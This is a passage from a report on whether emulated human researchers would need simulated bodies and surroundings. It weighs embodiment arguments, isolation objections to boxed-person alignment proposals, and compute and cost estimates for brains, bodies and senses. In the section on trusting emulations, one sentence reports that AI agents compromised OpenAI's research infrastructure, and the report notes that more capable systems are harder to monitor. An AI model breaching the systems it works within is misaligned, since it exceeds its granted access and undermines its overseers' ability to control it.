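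The boxed person and the 2025 essay restrict inputs for a different reason, which is to make the person easier to model. Modeling a person from inputs and outputs requires knowing what the inputs were. If the person can see a busy street and the record leaves it out, the model has to predict the traffic as well as the person. The 2025 essay calls this the biggest obstacle to getting the proposal right and suggests that training would need a very carefully constructed environment. That requirement applies to the living person during training, and the finished emulation could have a more pleasant environment.

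In all of these proposals, the person keeps a body and some kind of environment. By this report's definitions, the proposals are closest to a text link, and none describes a text-only interface. This makes them poor precedents for an operator who wants to remove the room.

### Working on a hard problem alone

The most vivid objection to Christiano's proposal concerns the person's state of mind. A commenter asked readers of *formalizing value extrapolation* to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question. They might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. The ten-year figure is a guess, not a finding from studies of isolated people, but a powerful AI's goal shouldn't depend on whether a prisoner is willing to cooperate.

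The commenter also saw problems with the obvious remedies. Nobody can simply cut out the parts of a brain responsible for boredom or resentment. Entertainment might distract the person or change their values. If the simulation ended as soon as the person answered, they might think mostly about their approaching death.

Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by creating "an extremely pleasant environment" to work in. They could also create a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The summary of the proposal in *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also includes the power to make virtual copies of oneself.

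Other commenters thought this reply asked too much of the first person. One said that early choices about the environment could affect everything that followed, and that building a world from nothing might change the builder's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. The same commenter worried that a lonely person might create an attractive companion, go on to stronger pleasures, and put off the problem forever.

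Another commenter argued that the first person would have to create the other people, organise them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. The commenter thought this was "far too hard for one person". Recreating Earth also raises a moral problem, because an accurate copy would include Earth's suffering, and a decent person might refuse to run it.

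Copies of the first person are the easiest colleagues to make, and making them doesn't require recreating Earth. They could divide up the work and check each other's arguments, although some people would probably enjoy the company of their copies and others would find it unbearable. The copies would also begin with the same education and blind spots. A thousand copies of a mathematician would not include a neuroscientist until some of them had spent years studying neuroscience.

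A simpler answer is to start with a group of people, which the mathematical definition allows. Leake suggested using many people who could work on alignment together, perhaps with something like video chat between the imagined days. A critic of QACI thought that six months of work by the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours by one person, but would make some other problems worse.

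More people would also protect against accidents. The same critic imagined a user, millions of days into a chain, dropping a coffee cup on the keyboard and sending the AI gibberish as its goal. Leake proposed giving 1,000 versions of the user slightly different questions and discarding garbled or missing answers. This should remove the result of a spilled coffee, but probably not a mistake that all 1,000 would make.

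A mathematical definition of a simulated researcher can include colleagues without using any more compute. An operator who ran emulated researchers would have to pay for every extra brain, as in Hanson's virtual offices, and run them all at about the same speed. A researcher running alone at 1,000 times human speed could talk only to ordinary people, whose answers would seem to take weeks.

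## The case that emulated people need a convincing body and world

An emulated researcher who waits weeks for each reply gets almost all of their experience from the simulated body and the room around it. Several writers on emulation expect that living with crude versions of these all day, possibly for years, would harm the researcher. They argue from physiology, thought experiments and how they imagine it would feel, because there are no emulated people to ask.

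### Living in merely adequate surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously argue that emulated people need convincing surroundings for long-term mental well-being. They think a person might adapt to a merely adequate environment, but would probably find it "confining or lacking in sensory stimulation". They also consider a body important for long-term function, particularly in humans.

However, they are only guessing that such a place would feel "confining", and the deprivation experiment they cite was much harsher than a plain virtual office.

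Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity might damage it, and that cheaper grades of emulation could make people prone to mental disorders, including new ones that don't occur in nature. They suggest the operator might then be liable. However, they mainly discuss shortcuts in the brain model, such as dividing each neuron into fewer parts. A crude body leaves the brain model accurate but gives it poor input, which might also harm a person, though Linssen and Koene don't argue that it would.

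### Whether an upload would stay sane

Commenters on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argued about what an upload's life would be like. One doubted that Dalrymple's plan would attract many volunteers. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, and one imagined "uploadonauts" who would train for the mission. Another said they would probably volunteer if they were about to die of cancer anyway.

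The sceptic answered that an astronaut who survives gets to go home, whereas an upload's body would certainly die and the person might wake with a degraded mind in a "probably deeply impoverished sensory environment". The sceptic expected the volunteers to be unusual, possibly fanatics, and the project could use only those who could also do the research.

An operator has a reason to care about an emulation's surroundings before scanning anyone, because scientists deciding whether to take part will want to know what life inside would be like. If they would have only a text terminal, those with the most to lose may refuse, and a safety project would probably rather copy those scientists than the ones who accept.

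The same commenter argued that keeping an upload sane, or even communicating with it, would require the illusion of a body and of a comprehensible, stimulating environment. The operator would have to simulate an unknown but probably large amount of biology outside the brain, some of which might vary between people. The commenter guessed that the body and surroundings would add 50% to the computing, while Hanson put the figure for a convincing virtual reality at under 1%.

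Another commenter called this an overstatement, because people whose injuries leave them unable to move or feel most of their bodies are unhappy about it but are still sane and able to communicate. The sceptic largely agreed and said that simulating the head might be enough, but still wouldn't volunteer. The sceptic added that very few people lose all their rich sensory input, and that nobody is quite sure what life is like for those who do.

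Severe spinal injury may be only a limited guide to how an emulated person would fare without a body. Someone with such an injury still has a heart, lungs, a gut and hormones, all of which affect the brain. An emulated person with only a simulated head would have none of these unless the operator supplied substitutes.

### What a virtual body would have to supply

In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg described in more detail what a virtual body must do. If objects didn't vibrate when touched, people would lose much of their sense of what the objects are. A body without momentum would probably move too fast to control. The shape of people's ears also helps them tell where a sound comes from, though software could reproduce this effect without simulating the ear.

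The body also contributes to emotions. Sandberg gives the example of a nervous person's fluttering stomach, which carries the signal to parts of the mind that hadn't yet received it, so fear would feel different without it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed that such bodily reactions help to guide decisions. If he is right, a numb body could affect a researcher's judgement as well as comfort. The uneasy feeling that a proof has gone wrong may be partly a feeling in the stomach, though it's hard to say how much a mathematician relies on it.

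Sandberg expects some body chemistry to matter too. A rise in blood glucose tends to improve memory. Adenosine, which builds up during waking hours, makes people feel tired. Ghrelin, a hunger hormone, subtly alters mood. Gut bacteria may influence anxiety, though Sandberg says only that nobody can yet assume they are irrelevant.

Sandberg suspects that even routine maintenance processes in the body might affect the "feel" of living, and that getting this right could take a fair bit of tinkering. He imagines an uploaded person restoring the glucose peak after virtual meals because it suited the simulated alcohol better. An operator might still want to remove some bodily processes, since a researcher who never tired could work longer.

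### A vat that turns into a body

The most ambitious argument that a mind needs a body starts from a thought experiment in which surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect its nerves to a computer that sends the signals a body would have sent. Philosophers usually assume that the person would notice no difference. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) asked what the vat would have to do for that to be true.

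A system that kept a brain alive outside the body would have to supply blood or something like it. The pump and the chemistry would have to follow the brain's own activity, because active regions need more blood than quiet ones and the pattern changes from moment to moment. Similarly, whenever the brain commands an eye movement, the signals on the optic nerve have to change to match, so the brain must control the devices that stimulate it.

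By this point the vat regulates itself, responds to the brain, and senses and acts under the brain's direction. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, conclude that it has become a substitute body. It needn't be made of flesh, but it would have to work in much the same way. They present this as the default hypothesis, which anyone who thinks a brain is enough for consciousness would have to disprove.

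Damasio had similarly thought that a brain with realistic bodily inputs might have some mind. But he thought that whoever supplied those inputs would have built a "body surrogate", and that the inputs probably wouldn't match real ones. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He asked why the brain wouldn't work normally if the inputs were exactly right, and argued that if nobody can get them right, the thought experiment fails.

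Thompson and Cosmelli answer that most of a brain's inputs result from its own activity, which is too unpredictable for anyone to prepare matching signals in advance. They leave open whether rougher signals could still support some kind of consciousness.

Cosmelli and Thompson's argument gives operators a good reason not to use recordings, since a taped heartbeat or a film of an office wouldn't respond to anything the researcher did. A body simulation provides the two-way connection they call for, because it computes its signals from the brain's latest commands. The argument therefore supports simulating a responsive body, but it gives almost no reason to simulate detailed surroundings.

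Some of it also doesn't carry over to software. Simulated neurons don't need oxygen, and an operator can pause them for a week without killing the emulated person. Thompson and Cosmelli ask for sensory and motor systems that are "synthetic, not virtual", which, taken literally, rules out even the most convincing simulated body. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which could go through all its usual internal states and still digest nothing. Someone who accepts the comparison should probably doubt that emulations can be conscious at all, and spending more on the simulation wouldn't remove that doubt.

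Other philosophers think the body is less fundamental to experience. Ned Block argues that it affects experience only by affecting the brain, so the right brain activity would produce the same experience whatever caused it. Jesse Prinz points out that people can feel pain in a missing limb, and that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks experience. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such findings explain the contents of experience in people who are already awake, but leave open what makes a creature conscious.

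An operator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because removing the body will change the brain's activity even if Block is right that the body is only a cause of what happens in the brain.

### How the body's signals reach mood, sleep and attention

Interoception is the sense of the body's internal state. Its signals go to parts of the brain that also influence alertness and emotion. Cosmelli and Thompson describe the route, drawing mainly on Damasio's work:

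1. The organs, muscles and inner ear send signals about the state of the body. These arrive mainly in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.
2. The brainstem and nearby regions send back commands that keep the body within safe limits, for example by changing the heart rate.
3. The brainstem also sends signals widely through the cortex. These set how alert the brain is and influence which regions work together.
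4. Regions involved in emotion and planning send signals back down to the brainstem. A worrying thought can therefore change the body, and the changed body affects the thoughts that follow.

Signals from breathing and heartbeat enter at the first step. Stretch receptors in the lungs, for instance, register each breath. The brainstem also helps the brain switch between waking and dreaming, so missing body signals might disturb sleep. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified a small region of the midbrain where circuits for attention and emotion meet signals from the senses and the motor system.

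Hunger and fatigue work partly through chemistry. To raise its fuel supply, the brain triggers a chain of hormones that acts on the adrenal glands. The glands release cortisol and adrenaline, the pancreas releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less glucose, which leaves more in the blood for the brain. Cortisol also returns to the brain and regulates this chain. If an operator deleted the adrenal glands without replacing them, the brain model might keep signaling for more cortisol because none would return to regulate the chain.

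Fatigue is a little different because much of the adenosine that makes people sleepy forms in the brain, so a detailed enough brain model might get tired even without a body.

An operator can't leave out a signal like blood glucose, because a brain model that depends on it has to be given some value. In a living person, a level of zero would mean coma and death. The safe choice that takes the least compute is a healthy constant, but a constant doesn't respond to events. If heart rate were fixed this way, a researcher who received terrible news would feel their heart go on beating sixty times a minute. Some people might find this restful, but others might develop depersonalization, a persistent feeling of detachment from one's own body or thoughts. Even standing up might feel odd, because the sense of posture depends partly on blood pressure and the weight of the abdominal organs.

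All this makes it likely that removing the body's signals would alter the mind as well as its comfort, but the anatomy doesn't show by how much. Cosmelli and Thompson also cite brain-imaging studies in which some regions of the cortex were more active at rest than during tasks, and an estimate that the brain needs at most 1% of its energy to handle the demands of its environment. They suggest that the resting brain is monitoring the body, but it could just as well be occupied with memories and plans. The 1% estimate might even mean that a plain room would make little difference.

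### Simple signals and brains that adapt

None of this requires an operator to simulate a heart cell by cell. Sandberg and Bostrom note that relatively simple models can already simulate blood oxygen accurately and might be enough to make exertion affect the brain as it should. Similar models could handle nutrients and hormones.

A virtual heart might then be little more than a rate, a pressure, and some rules for how both respond to fear or climbing stairs. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an operator could probably leave out the spleen. He thinks the hard part is finding out what controls the production of each chemical. That is mostly research, which an operator would do once rather than for every emulation.

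Cosmelli and Thompson's best evidence for a more complicated body comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. Its feeding muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on what they did before. The scientists who modelled them concluded that the muscles and their chemistry have computing ability comparable to that of the nervous system controlling them, and thought this could be true of vertebrates too. But *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 neurons. A human has about four million times as many, and it seems unlikely that human muscles are four million times as complicated.

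A ferret experiment that they cite is more encouraging for operators than they suggest. Researchers used software to let infant ferrets hear as if through adult ears. The results suggested that a developmental change in how the auditory cortex represents the location of sounds came entirely from changes outside the nervous system. So the ears matter a great deal, but software could substitute for them, and the infant brains could use what it supplied.

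Brains can also adapt to bodies that are slightly wrong. Sandberg expects new emulations to spend an "inordinate time" fine-tuning their bodies, and thinks people could even learn to use an extra pair of arms with enough practice.

Adaptation depends on learning, however, and Dalrymple wrote in the comments on his plan that he knew of no process likely to produce an upload that could learn. An upload that couldn't form memories would never get used to its body. It also wouldn't remember being bored, so a dull room might do it less harm.

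### Whether healthy surroundings have to be convincing

A person might stay healthy in surroundings less convincing than Sandberg and Bostrom's standard. A researcher might know that the sunset outside the office window is a picture and not be troubled by it. Some departures from reality might even be improvements. Linssen and Koene mention the brain's limited oxygen supply as something an emulation might be better off without.

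A convincing environment can also be unhealthy. An exact replica of a prison cell would pass Sandberg and Bostrom's test and still be confining. They object that merely adequate surroundings would lack stimulation, but an operator could fix that by adding variety, company or things to do, without making anything look more real.

This reply is stronger for the room than for the body. People can get used to an obviously artificial window, and knowing that it is artificial may even help. That knowledge wouldn't help with an artificial heartbeat, because the brainstem would still receive a signal that didn't match the person's fear. An operator who wanted to save compute would therefore be wise to simplify the surroundings first and keep the body responsive.

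### Findings that would count against each side

Emulation would allow an experiment that nobody can do on living people. An operator could start several copies of one researcher from the same saved state. Some copies would have body signals that respond to what they do and feel, and others would have constant signals. Within each group, some would live in lifelike surroundings and others in a plain office.

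Linssen and Koene list tests that could track how the copies were doing. In the Stroop test, a person names the ink colour of a printed word, which may spell a different colour. In the N-back test, the person watches a series of letters or numbers and responds when one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests straight after uploading, before the new life can change the person's outlook. The operator would also want to record sleep, mood and the quality of the research.

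If copies with simple, responsive bodies and plain offices were doing as well after a simulated year as copies in lifelike surroundings, that would count heavily against the view that emulated people need a convincing world. If the copies in the simpler setting declined, then recovered when the operator restored the detail, the people who expect simple signals to be enough would be wrong.

The copies with constant body signals would test Cosmelli and Thompson's view more directly. They point out that in a living person any change in the neurons sets off changes throughout the body, so nobody can hold one constant while studying the other. In an emulation, researchers could hold the body signals constant while the simulated brain runs. If a copy with a constant heartbeat and constant hormones stayed alert, had normal moods and remained recognisably the same person, it would be hard to argue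 that a normal mind depends on a body that responds to it. Supporters of their view could still doubt that the copy was conscious.

The copies' own reports would matter too, because Sandberg warns that a system can behave well without having the right feel. But a copy that expects the operator to delete it for complaining has a reason to say everything is fine. The experiment would also expose some copies to conditions that might harm them. Starting with emulated mice would avoid doing this to people. But mice rely heavily on smell, and Sandberg says little is known about how things smell to them, so a virtual mouse might do badly just because its world smelled wrong.

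## The view that emulated researchers would be too expensive to matter

Running several copies of a scientist for a simulated year, to see how they cope with different surroundings, might cost more than anyone would pay. One recent estimate is that an hour of an emulated person's experience costs $8,000 to $40,000, or $70 million to $350 million per copy for the year.

The estimate comes from a 2026 LessWrong memo whose author thinks brain emulation probably won't matter during the development of advanced AI. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, the memo concludes that emulation is unlikely to be a competitive or cost-effective route to better or safer AI. The author wrote the memo with an AI system, which produced most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, so the figures are rough.

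### What an hour of work would cost

The author estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 high-end AI processors. Renting them at about $2 an hour each would cost about $40,000 an hour. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, depending largely on how far programmers could shrink the stored description of the brain's synapses.

An emulation that runs faster than a living person gets more done in each hour of rented computing time. The author thinks five times human speed is about the limit, which brings the cost down to $8,000 per hour of experience. A senior human worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulated one would cost 40 times as much at that speed and 200 times as much at human speed. Varying the hardware cost as well widens the range to between 20 and 400 times.

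The comparison also treats every hour as a working hour. By Hanson's arithmetic, allowing for normal rest triples the hardware bill, from $8,000 to $24,000 or from $40,000 to $120,000. A living scientist's salary needs no such adjustment, because employers don't pay separately for sleep.

### Why the speed limit is so low

A brain simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every processor has to finish one step before any can start the next. Each step can take up to 100 microseconds of real time at human speed, but only 20 at five times human speed.

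According to the memo's calculations, updating the neurons would take about 11 microseconds per step on 20,000 processors. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the processors to exchange signals. At ten times, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone would take. At 100 times, each step must finish in one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and return.

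The limit of five is easier to raise than the limit of 100. An operator could rent twice as many processors and give each one half as many neurons, which might allow ten times human speed at about the same cost per hour of experience. A simpler neuron model would also help, if it were accurate enough. But extra processors don't make messages travel faster. Even reaching human speed would be an achievement, since the human-sized network that Lu and colleagues tested ran far slower.

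If the author is right, the long waits in some alignment proposals won't arise. To an emulated researcher running at five times human speed, a colleague's one-hour delay feels like five hours, which is a normal wait for an e-mail. Live conversation would still be awkward, because someone speaking 150 words a minute would seem to the emulation to say one word every two seconds. The operator could slow the emulation to human speed for a meeting, but an hour of experience would then cost $40,000 instead of $8,000. So the operator might well prefer recorded messages to live calls, even if the room and its furniture cost almost nothing to simulate.

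### AI researchers would probably come first

Max Schons, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guesses that the first human emulation might be possible by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo's author expects AI to match people at most intellectual tasks well before then.

Such AI could speed up the remaining research, but some steps would still take months:

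1. Learning how neurons change with experience would take 3 to 12 months, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
2. Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take another 2 to 4 months.
3. Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take 2 to 4 months more.

The author thinks the sequence might take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more than a year if it didn't. By then, AI systems that were already as good as human researchers would have had another year to improve.

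AI already does a large share of the research at the companies that build it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

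Emulations would cost far more to run than AI agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, which would pay for less than four minutes of one emulation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users' bills reached up to $23,000 a day, which would pay for only about 35 minutes.

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests rapid change. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude models were leading 26% of the work of building its AI in August, up from below 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively attributed about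 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check much of this.

An emulated scientist might still be better than AI agents at choosing what to work on. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Because that advantage is already shrinking in 2026, it is a weak reason to expect demand for emulated scientists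 in the 2040s.

### Whether an emulation would be easier to trust

Many supporters of emulation care less about cheap labour than about having researchers with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggested that emulation wouldn't be a stable end state but might help people build safe AI. On that view, a few dependable researchers at a critical time could be worth running at almost any price.

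The memo questions whether emulated researchers would be dependable. Small chemical changes can alter how a person thinks. Antidepressants affect emotional processing, for example, and benzodiazepines impair memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might drift in similar ways, and the memo suggests it could end up "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would live in circumstances nobody has faced before. Engineers, by contrast, can inspect and test AI systems extensively, and will have spent far more effort on making them safe.

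AI developers have had reasons to doubt their systems too. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The company admits that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Supporters of emulation can also argue that a brain model accurate enough to work will probably have motives close to the original person's, whereas a very capable AI can have quite different goals. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a faithful emulation to a poorly understood AI, but it depends on being able to tell whether the emulation is faithful.

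Living people are a more serious rival. They have human values, and researchers can interview them about those values without destroying their brains. An operator who wants human judgement could hire 40 senior people for the price of one emulated researcher at $8,000 an hour. One use for that judgement is checking AI-generated mathematics. After OpenAI released a batch in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the same day. More AI-generated mathematics will need more checking, but living mathematicians can do it, probably with AI tools.

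The remaining tasks are those that need one particular person. A project can't hire a second copy of a living scientist, so if one person's judgement is much better than everyone else's, it might make sense to pay 40 times the usual rate for an emulation of them. An emulation might also let a trusted person think about a question for five years while only one year passes outside. These uses are possible, but they would employ very few people.

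### A halt that leaves time for emulation

The memo's author thinks emulations are most likely to matter if governments stop the development of more powerful AI. Emulated researchers would then have time to do useful safety work before better AI systems overtook them. The author gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics would permit such a halt. The chance of both is therefore 1%, but the two estimates are only guesses.

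A halt also has to last until the emulation is ready. If building the emulation takes *T* months and the halt has the same small chance *h* of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts that long is about *e*^(−*hT*). For a 12-month build, that chance is 37% if halts last 12 months on average and 72% if they last three years on average.

The 12-month figure applies only if very capable AI already exists and can help with the neuroscience. If a halt came before anyone had built such AI, emulation would stay on roughly its present schedule, and the halt would probably have to last for decades. If it came later, more powerful systems would already exist, and people might be tempted to use them for the research instead.

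There is some support for slowing down inside the industry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which is far less than a year-long international halt.

When new security rules in August limited work on OpenAI's Astra model, the number of processors assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the processors Astra lost. A wider halt on AI training could free far more processors and push down the $2 rental price, making emulations cheaper. But companies might instead use the processors to serve existing AI models to more customers.

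Preparing for this scenario could have its own risks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but warns that a programme that solved only part of the problem would probably speed up AI instead. The memo describes this effect as tiny, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day and emulation by only about a third of a month, so neither effect gives funders much reason to act.

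### What operators would want from a few expensive people

The author estimates that 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. An operator who ran one when cheaper AI and living experts were available would presumably do so because the task needed that particular person, or at least a human mind. The operator would then have a strong reason to keep the emulated person normal.

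Someone might run an emulation to learn what a thoughtful person would value after years of reflection. If that person had spent those years with only a text interface, nobody could tell whether the conclusions came from reflection or isolation. Strange surroundings would also make it harder to check the emulation for errors. If the emulated person became withdrawn and suspicious, the cause might be an error in the brain model or the lack of familiar surroundings, and the operator would have to provide a familiar room to find out.

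Comfort would add little to the cost of running an emulation. If Hanson is right that convincing virtual reality costs under 1% as much as running the mind, it would add less than $400 to an hourly cost of $40,000. Each emulation's share of design costs would be larger because so few would split them. A $300 million virtual building shared by 20 emulations would cost $15 million each, but that is only about 4% of the cost of running one continuously for a year.

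This protection depends on what the operator needs a human for. An operator who wants a famous scientist's opinion on a single proof may start a copy, show it the proof and end it the same afternoon, with little concern for the quality of its simulated surroundings. An emulated person who has to exercise sound judgement for years would need much better conditions.

The view also depends on emulations staying expensive. If their cost fell 40-fold, the fastest ones would cost about as much per hour as a living senior researcher. Cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too, so emulations might never compete with it. But they could start to replace living experts in jobs that require a human, and operators might then run thousands of them and look for savings.

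## What simulating a body and a world costs beside simulating a brain

Hanson put simulated bodies and rooms at under 1% of the cost of running emulations, and the LessWrong sceptic put them at an extra 50%, but neither gave a calculation. The figures needed for a calculation come from work on simulating muscles, rendering films and modelling neurons for other purposes. Scaling them up gives rough engineering estimates, since nobody has measured the cost of simulating a human brain or a human's body and surroundings.

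The estimates are in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of computing speed. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s.

### Muscles and bones

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a full body with realistic muscles would take on the order of 100 TFLOP/s. They started from a 2005 simulation of 30 upper-limb muscles, divided into a million small blocks, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame. The human body has about 600 muscles, so they multiplied the work by 20. They don't give a frame rate, and the processor ran at perhaps a few billion operations a second. At 30 frames a second, the whole body would need 144 TFLOP/s if the processor ran at one billion operations a second and 432 TFLOP/s if it ran at three billion, so the estimate could easily be several times too low.

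Most of this computation is spent simulating flesh that bulges and stretches. A 2004 model with 200 rigid bones that could move in more than 300 ways ran on an ordinary workstation. An emulated researcher who mostly sits at a desk might need little more than that, because the brain mainly needs signals about where its limbs are and how hard the muscles are pulling. Body chemistry should take far less computation than the muscles. Updating 5,000 compounds once a second, with a thousand operations for each, would take five million FLOP/s.

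### Sight, sound and the other senses

The usual figure for vision comes from *Graphics Turing Test*, a 2006 paper from a physics laboratory. In it, McGuigan asked how much computing power it would take to draw an interactive scene that people couldn't tell from reality. In one version of the test, a person sits in a vehicle with screens for windows and may wear a patch over one eye, because depth is hard to fake convincingly.

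McGuigan started from a computer-generated film of the Parthenon that looked essentially real even to graphics professionals. Each frame had taken two hours on one processor, so drawing 30 frames a second would take 216,000 processors. At 4.8 billion operations a second each, they would provide 1,037 TFLOP/s. McGuigan assumed that the processors would lose half their capacity waiting for one another, leaving 518 TFLOP/s of useful work. The two figures are the same estimate before and after that loss, though Sandberg and Bostrom present them as a range.

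One estimate for simulating sound is up to 16 TFLOP/s for a room two metres long, wide and high. This method solves the equations of air vibration throughout the room, so the compute needed grows with the volume. An office of 50 cubic metres would take 100 TFLOP/s, and a lecture hall of 5,000 cubic metres would take 10,000, far more than the graphics. Software can instead trace sound along straight paths, much as it traces light, with a fraction of the computation, so nobody would need to use the full method.

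They don't give separate figures for the remaining senses. Realistic touch may need about a thousand updates a second, against 30 for vision, but only where the skin touches something. Smell is probably simple to compute because human noses are slow and imprecise, though someone would have to decide which molecules to include. Balance depends on gravity and a little fluid in the inner ear, so simulating it takes very little computation.

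Sandberg and Bostrom put the total for all the senses at several hundred TFLOP/s. This can be less than McGuigan's figure for vision alone because McGuigan assumes a complete picture that is equally sharp everywhere. An emulation needs only the light that reaches its simulated retinas, which see sharply only near the centre. Suppose the sharp part covers a tenth of the picture and the rest needs a tenth of the detail. The renderer then does 19% of the work, and 518 TFLOP/s falls to about 98. The sharp part has to move with the person's gaze, but the body simulation already calculates where the eyes are pointing.

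### The brain

The cost of the brain is much less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of detail, three of which are useful here:

- At 10^15 FLOP/s, the model tracks 100 million groups of neurons and updates the connections between them 100 times a second.
- At 10^18 FLOP/s, it tracks every neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another.
- At 10^22 FLOP/s, it divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and updates each one's electrical state 10,000 times a second.

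The middle figure, 10^18, may contain an arithmetic error, because its stated inputs (10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second) multiply to 10^19.

The lowest level probably wouldn't produce an emulation at all. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their longer report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say a minimal emulation must model individual neurons and run on the timescale of their spikes. A model that averages over groups of neurons does neither. They estimate that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory.

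The full report covers two reference models. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the second model falls far short of full biological detail. Both models leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and the long-term changes needed to form new memories.

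The 2026 memo that priced an hour of emulated experience starts from the five-compartment model, which it estimates needs 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. Simulating 170 trillion synapses takes 98% of that, because each synapse needs about eight operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second. Nearly all of these updates change nothing important, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once.

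With this method and less precise arithmetic, the memo's estimate falls to between 3×10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, with a central value of 6×10^17, even after adding long-term learning. Memory then becomes the limit. Holding 1 to 3.5 petabytes of synapse data takes 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the H100 class, the memo's reference AI chip, with 80 gigabytes each. These savings are projections, and no one has shown that they work at this scale.

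### The interface share

The interface share is the fraction of an emulation's total computing cost that goes to its body and environment:

*interface share* = *E* / (*B* + *E*)

*E* is the cost of the body and environment, and *B* is the cost of the brain. Taking 100 TFLOP/s for the body and 400 for the senses gives *E* = 5×10^14 FLOP/s. The share then depends on the brain model:

| Brain model | *B* (FLOP/s) | Interface share |
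|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 33% |
| Five-compartment neurons, after savings | 6×10^17 | 0.08% |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.05% |
| Five-compartment neurons, before savings | 1.4×10^19 | 0.004% |
| Detailed electrical model | 10^22 | 0.000005% |

If bodies and rooms take up 0.05% of the total computing, deleting them for 1,000 emulated researchers would free half the computing needed to run one more. Even that overstates the saving, because some of the body has to stay. If the share is 33%, the same deletion would free enough computing for 500 more researchers.

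Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating convincing senses takes a "minuscule fraction" of the computation needed to simulate the brain. This is true of every level of brain simulation they list that could plausibly be an emulation, but not of the lowest level.

These figures also show how much detail an extra 0.1% of compute would allow, which nobody worked out in Hanson's exchange on LessWrong. If the brain takes 6×10^17 FLOP/s, 0.1% is 600 TFLOP/s, roughly enough to simulate the full body and the convincing world together. Hanson's other figure, under 1%, holds for any brain that takes more than about 5×10^16 FLOP/s. The sceptic's extra 50% would make the body and surroundings one third of the total. For the memo's brain, they would have to take 600 times as much compute as the 2008 roadmap suggests to reach that share.

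### Counting chips

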